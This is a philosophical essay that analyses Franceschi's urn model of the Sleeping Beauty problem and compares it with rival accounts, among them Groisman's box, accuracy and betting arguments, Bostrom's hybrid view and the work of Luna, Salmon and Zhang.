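The best reply on Franceschi's behalf is that "as object" settles what the units are as well as what "red" means. If a linked pair is one thing, then the pooled urn holds 1000 things, and a person drawing at random should be equally likely to get any of them. For example, the experimenter could put each linked pair in one bag and each ordinary ball in a bag of its own, then ask the person to draw a bag. Heads then has a probability of 500/1000 = 1/2, even with 1000 runs pooled. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1, that of drawing a green one is 1/2, and that of Heads given red is 1/2, so all the object values are correct. On the colour reading, the units are the 1500 balls, and the probability of Heads is 1/3. With this addition, the two readings do lead to the two answers, and the model is consistent.

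The result of 1/2 depends entirely on this addition, however, and the addition does not follow from linking the balls. A hand that is equally likely to touch any of the 1500 balls will touch a linked one two times out of three. The links determine whether a second ball comes out with the one touched, but they do not affect which ball is touched. Getting 1/2 from the pooled urn requires assuming that a pair is no more likely to be drawn than a single ball. For Beauty, this amounts to assuming that a Tails run should weigh no more than a Heads run, which halfers and thirders already disputed.

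Another of Franceschi's variants shows how little depends on the contrast between ordinary and linked balls. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday if the coin lands Heads, and on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday if it lands Tails. Franceschi models this with a linked pair, red and green, for Heads, and a linked triplet, red, green and blue, for Tails. He says that his solution applies straightforwardly but doesn't give the figures, which are easy to work out. Over 1000 runs there are 1000 wakings after Heads and 1500 after Tails, so counting by wakings gives

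P(Heads) = 1000/2500 = 2/5.

Counting by objects, there are 500 pairs and 500 triplets, so the probability of Heads is 1/2. In general, if there are a wakings after Heads and b after Tails, counting wakings gives a/(a + b) and counting objects always gives 1/2. Every ball in this urn is linked to at least one other, as is every waking, so pooling the wakings cannot mean adding a whole object to part of another. The two methods still give different answers because a triplet stands for three wakings and a pair for two.

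## Other proposals that the question is ambiguous, and the objections to them

Berry Groisman said before Franceschi, in 2008, that 1/2 and 1/3 answer different questions. Delabre names Franceschi among the people Groisman's article inspired. Other writers attribute the two answers to different ways of measuring accuracy or of settling a bet.

### Putting balls into a box and picking one out

In *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, Groisman replaces Beauty with a machine. The machine tosses a fair coin and puts one green ball into a box after Heads or two red balls after Tails. After a large number N of tosses, the box holds about N/2 green balls and N red ones. If the machine then picks a ball at random, the probability that it is green is

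(N/2) / (3N/2) = 1/3.

But the machine puts in a green ball exactly when the coin lands Heads, so the probability that it does so on any given toss is 1/2. Groisman concludes that "the coin landed Heads" does not describe a definite event until one specifies a set-up. Its probability is 1/2 under the coin-tossing set-up, but under the waking set-up it means "this waking is a Heads waking", which has probability 1/3. Beauty therefore never changes her mind about the coin, because her credence of 1/3 is about the waking rather than the toss.

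Groisman, however, thinks Beauty should say 1/3, because the researchers question her when she wakes and so are asking about the waking set-up. To support this, he imagines 365 wakings after Tails and one after Heads, where the choice is between 1/2 and 1/366 and few people would want to defend 1/2. He is a thirder who also explains why 1/2 seems right. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) adopts his distinction but attributes the difficulty to the wording of the question.

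Franceschi says that Groisman's distinction roughly parallels his own, but he denies that putting a ball in differs from taking one out, because a linked partner comes along either way. That is true of his urn, but Groisman's point is about how often an ordinary ball is added or drawn. The experimenter adds one after about half of the tosses, but only a third of the balls in the full urn are ordinary, whether or not the others are linked.

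Groisman's box has a different weakness. It involves two random processes, the toss and the pick, while Beauty's experiment involves only the toss, since nobody picks her present waking out of a collection. *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, a forum post from 2024, considers a machine that tosses once, fills the box and immediately picks a ball, which makes the probability of green 1/2. Thirders would object that the machine should pick twice after Tails because the researchers question Beauty twice, and the original dispute would resume. According to the post, the two sides disagree about what kind of random selection "this waking" is, and people who accept that there are two questions usually still believe that theirs is the one the researchers asked. A commenter replies that no selection takes place, so the choice depends on whether one cares about being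 right at each waking or once per run.

### Accuracy and bets

Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton had already developed a version of that idea in 2005. They measure the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Beauty's credence in Heads is h, her inaccuracy is (1 − h)² at a Heads waking and h² at each Tails waking. Suppose that she wants to minimise the total she expects over all the wakings of a run. This is

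½(1 − h)² + ½(2h²),

which is smallest when h is 1/3. If she wants to minimise the average inaccuracy within a run instead, the expression is

½(1 − h)² + ½h²,

which is smallest when h is 1/2. Kierland and Monton regard both answers as permissible. On their account the ambiguity is in Beauty's aim, whereas Franceschi looks for it in the word "waking". They hold that only 1/2 is right in a variant where Tails leads to the creation of a duplicate of Beauty, because each person then wakes only once and has only one inaccuracy to count.

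There are more than two ways of combining the scores. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* illustrates this with two runs, the first landing Heads and the second Tails, which produce three inaccuracies between them. One could add them up, but one could also average them over all three wakings. If Beauty knows that there will be two runs and minimises that average, her best credence in Heads for the current run is 5/12. To see this, take the expected share of Heads wakings: it is 1 if both coins land Heads, 1/3 if one does and 0 if neither does, so

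(1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 0) = 5/12.

With more runs the figure falls towards 1/3. So anyone who counts an answer as correct because it serves some accuracy goal may also have to accept 5/12.

Bets produce the same split. Suppose that at every waking Beauty bets on Heads, winning £2 if she is right and losing £1 if she is wrong. Over 1000 runs she wins £1000 at the 500 Heads wakings and loses £1000 at the 1000 Tails wakings. She breaks even, so these odds are fair for a credence in Heads of 1/3. If the bookmaker settles only one bet per run, she loses only £500 after Tails and needs to win just £1 per Heads run to break even, which is fair for a credence of 1/2.

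The odds Beauty should accept when she bets at every waking need not tell us what her credence should be, because betting twice after Tails doubles her total stake. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, compares the bet to a game that pays 1 after Heads and 2 after Tails. A hundred games pay about 150 (Zhang's figure of 300 is a slip), and a third of that comes from Heads, but nobody would conclude that the coin lands Heads a third of the time. A halfer who knows she will bet twice after Tails can ask for odds of two to one. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* therefore holds that halfers and thirders will agree to the same bets.

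Philosophers have also designed sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Zhang discusses two, one by Christopher Hitchcock and one by Rachael Briggs. Each combines a bet on Sunday, when everyone's credence in Heads is 1/2, with a bet at every waking. Leaving out the small bonuses that make Beauty positively want to accept, the results are these:

| Target | Total if Heads | Total if Tails |
|---|---|---|
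| A halfer who considers each waking's bet by itself | −15 + 10 = −5 | 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 |
| A thirder who expects to choose alike at both wakings | 15 − 20 = −5 | −15 + 5 + 5 = −5 |

The halfer in the table follows causal decision theory, so she considers only what her present choice brings about. The thirder follows evidential decision theory, so she can treat her present choice as a sign of what she chooses on the other day. If they exchange decision theories, both avoid a sure loss. The bets therefore test each credence only in combination with a decision theory.

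Zhang argues that the evidential theory suits the problem better, which would favour 1/2. One of Zhang's reasons is that on Monday Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's choice, so this is not a standard case for the causal theory. But the causal theory is concerned with whether one choice causes another, and since the drug erases Beauty's memory of Monday's choice, that choice has no effect on Tuesday's.

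### Bostrom's third way

Franceschi credits Nick Bostrom with opening a third way out of the dispute, but Bostrom's hybrid model does not treat the question as ambiguous. Bostrom is a double halfer, so he answers 1/2 both on waking and on learning that it is Monday. If Tails leads to a million further wakings, a thirder must be almost certain of Tails on waking, and a follower of Lewis must be almost certain of Heads on learning that it is Monday. Part of the model's appeal is that it avoids both results.

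Bostrom has to explain why the number of wakings does not matter. Laureano Luna (2020) reports in *Sleeping Beauty: Exploring a Neglected Solution* that Bostrom admits about a third of the wakings in a long series of runs would be Heads wakings, but holds that people should reason differently about actual wakings and wakings that would take place if the researchers repeated the experiment. Luna objects that probability, unlike statistics, deals with possible cases as well as actual ones.

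Franceschi's object reading gives the same values for Heads as Bostrom's view, but only because it makes Monday certain from the start. For Bostrom, "it is Monday" is a claim about today, and Beauty learns something when she hears it.

Luna reports an objection by Michael Titelbaum that shows how much hangs on claims about today. The researchers toss a coin on Monday night to decide about Tuesday, and toss it again on Tuesday night whatever the result. On waking, Beauty should surely have a credence of 1/2 that today's toss will land Heads. This can happen in two ways: it is Monday and Monday's toss lands Heads, or it is Tuesday and Tuesday's toss does. With the halfer's 1/2 for Heads-Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday, the total is

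1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.

The thirder's figures give 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. The object reading cannot express "today's toss", so Franceschi would have to use the colour reading here, which would give the right result. But he would then have to explain why Beauty may switch readings when the researchers ask about Monday's toss.

### Can Beauty have two credences in Heads?

Delabre doubts that distinguishing two questions solves anything. A Heads waking is by definition a waking that follows Heads, so when Beauty says she is in one, she is saying that the coin landed Heads. He grants that counting tosses and counting wakings give different results, and that the puzzle may contain two problems. But he finds the researchers' question simple and complete, and asks why Beauty could not give one answer to it and prove it right.

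Luna turns this worry into the principle that a rational person who knows that one claim is true if and only if another is true has the same credence in both. Beauty knows that her present waking is a Heads waking if and only if the coin landed Heads, so by this principle she cannot have credence 1/3 in one and 1/2 in the other. Elga relies on the same step when he infers her credence in Heads from her credence in Heads-Monday. Groisman mentions the connection between the two claims but, as Luna points out, does not deal with the difficulty.

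The principle is compatible with Franceschi's two senses of "Monday". "Today is Monday" and "this run includes a Monday waking" are not equivalent, since only the second is true on a Tuesday, so Beauty can consistently give them credences of 2/3 and 1. But the coin landed Heads in exactly the same circumstances whether she thinks of her wakings as stretches of time or as parts of an object, so the principle allows her only one credence in Heads.

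Luna rejects the principle, arguing that it holds only when both claims belong to the same sample space, meaning a list of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. On the roll of a die, "even and above 3" and "4 or 6" cover the same outcomes, so they must be equally probable. But the outcomes of the coin toss are two ways the world might be, while the outcomes of Beauty's waking are three situations she might be in. If the two lists cannot be combined, it makes no sense to say that the claims cover the same outcomes.

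He contrasts this with a case where the lists do combine. Someone tosses a coin in one room and, in another, draws one of three cards, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails". There are six equally likely combinations. If we learn that the coin and the card match, three remain, and the coin landed Heads in one of them, so our credence in Heads should fall to 1/3. The match is informative because it might not have happened. Beauty's coin and waking were bound to match, so their matching gives her no information. Luna therefore thinks her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2, even though her credence that this is a Heads waking is 1/3.

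Trying to combine these figures leads to a contradiction. Let Heads have a probability of 1/2 and Monday 2/3, and let Monday be certain after Heads and have a probability of 1/2 after Tails. Bayes' rule gives

P(Heads | Monday) = (1 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

But Heads-Monday would have a probability of 1/2 and Tails-Monday 1/4, so the probability of Heads on a Monday would be 2/3. Luna concludes that the two sample spaces are incompatible. It seems at least as natural to conclude that one of the starting figures is wrong. Elga's credences of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 fit into a single space, and so do Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Luna rules out both because half of all tosses land Heads and a third of all wakings follow Heads, but thirders and halfers were arguing about which of these frequencies should guide Beauty's credence.

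Rejecting the principle can also lose Beauty money. Suppose that at each waking she can trade two tickets. One pays £6 if the coin landed Heads, and the other pays £6 if this is a Heads waking. If her credences set her prices, she will buy the first for £3 and sell the second for £2. The payments on the tickets always cancel out, so she loses £1 at every waking. Luna notes that Peter Lewis, who also rejects the principle, does not think betting arguments for it apply to Sleeping Beauty. But the usual objection, that Tails doubles the number of bets, fails here because Tails doubles both tickets.

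### Defences of a single answer

Salmon uses the distinction between "this waking" and "some waking" to argue that 1/3 is the only correct answer. He gives the example of a prince who watches Beauty on video. On Tuesday the prince sees a waking but does not know whether it is live or a recording of Monday's. The prince has taken no drug and knows what day it is. Salmon argues that the prince's credence in Heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 because the prince now knows of a particular waking. He concludes that neither amnesia nor uncertainty about the date is essential to the problem.

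But the prince is a poor substitute for Beauty because, like the person who draws a single ball from Salmon's urn, he sees only one video per run, and about half of the videos he sees follow Heads. Salmon replies, as he does for the urn, that the question is about the waking itself. Yet if the prince took bets on Heads at two to one, winning £1 after Tails and losing £2 after Heads, he would lose about £500 over the 1000 runs. A doubled stake would not explain the loss, because he bets only once per run.

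*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for 1/3 from the viewpoint of an outsider who may or may not meet Beauty. In a simple case, a visitor comes on a random day, Monday or Tuesday. The visitor finds her awake with probability 3/4, and the coin has landed Heads in a third of those cases. A halfer can reply that the visitor has learned something Beauty has not, because the visitor might have found her asleep. But Beauty and the visitor can tell each other everything they know, and the halfer must then explain why they should still disagree. *Bayesian Beauty* derives all the rival numbers from different starting probabilities within one framework, and still defends 1/3.

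Zhang defends 1/2 just as firmly. Zhang praises Groisman's box as an illustration but thinks the researchers' question is like putting a green ball into the box, whereas Groisman thinks it is like picking one out. Their disagreement supports the forum post's complaint that people can accept both questions and still keep their original answers.

Zhang also responds to a variant of Titelbaum's in which Beauty sees coloured paper. A friend rolls a die on Sunday. After an odd number, the friend will show her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and after an even number the reverse, provided that she is awake. The coin and the die have four equally likely combinations. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out Heads with an even number, which leaves three combinations and a credence in Heads of 1/3. The same happens if she sees blue, so it seems that she should answer 1/3 before she looks. Zhang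 replies that red and blue do not exclude each other, since after Tails both appear during the run. Red appears in a run with probability 3/4, and

P(Heads | red appears) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3,

which is consistent with a probability of 1/2 for Heads overall.

The arithmetic is right, and it rests on the same overlap that Franceschi represents with linked balls. But it has an awkward consequence for both of them. Beauty answers 1/2 with her eyes closed, knowing that she will answer 1/3 as soon as she opens them, whatever colour she sees. On the object reading, too, learning that a waking with red paper occurs raises the probability of Tails to 2/3. So even someone who takes Beauty's wakings as objects can keep the answer 1/2 only while Beauty notices nothing that might distinguish one waking from another.

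### The reception of Franceschi's paper

Franceschi's 2010 preprint seems to have drawn no direct reply, with one possible exception. Luna and Zhang both discuss Groisman, but neither cites Franceschi, and Delabre's remarks on Franceschi date from 2008, before the preprint. *Insaisissable Belle au bois dormant* (2015), published in *Philosophia Scientiae*, may be a reply. It examines three attempts to solve the problem, and its abstract describes one as a frequentist settlement that proposes an "ontological" reading of probabilities. That resembles Franceschi's approach, but the abstract does not name him.
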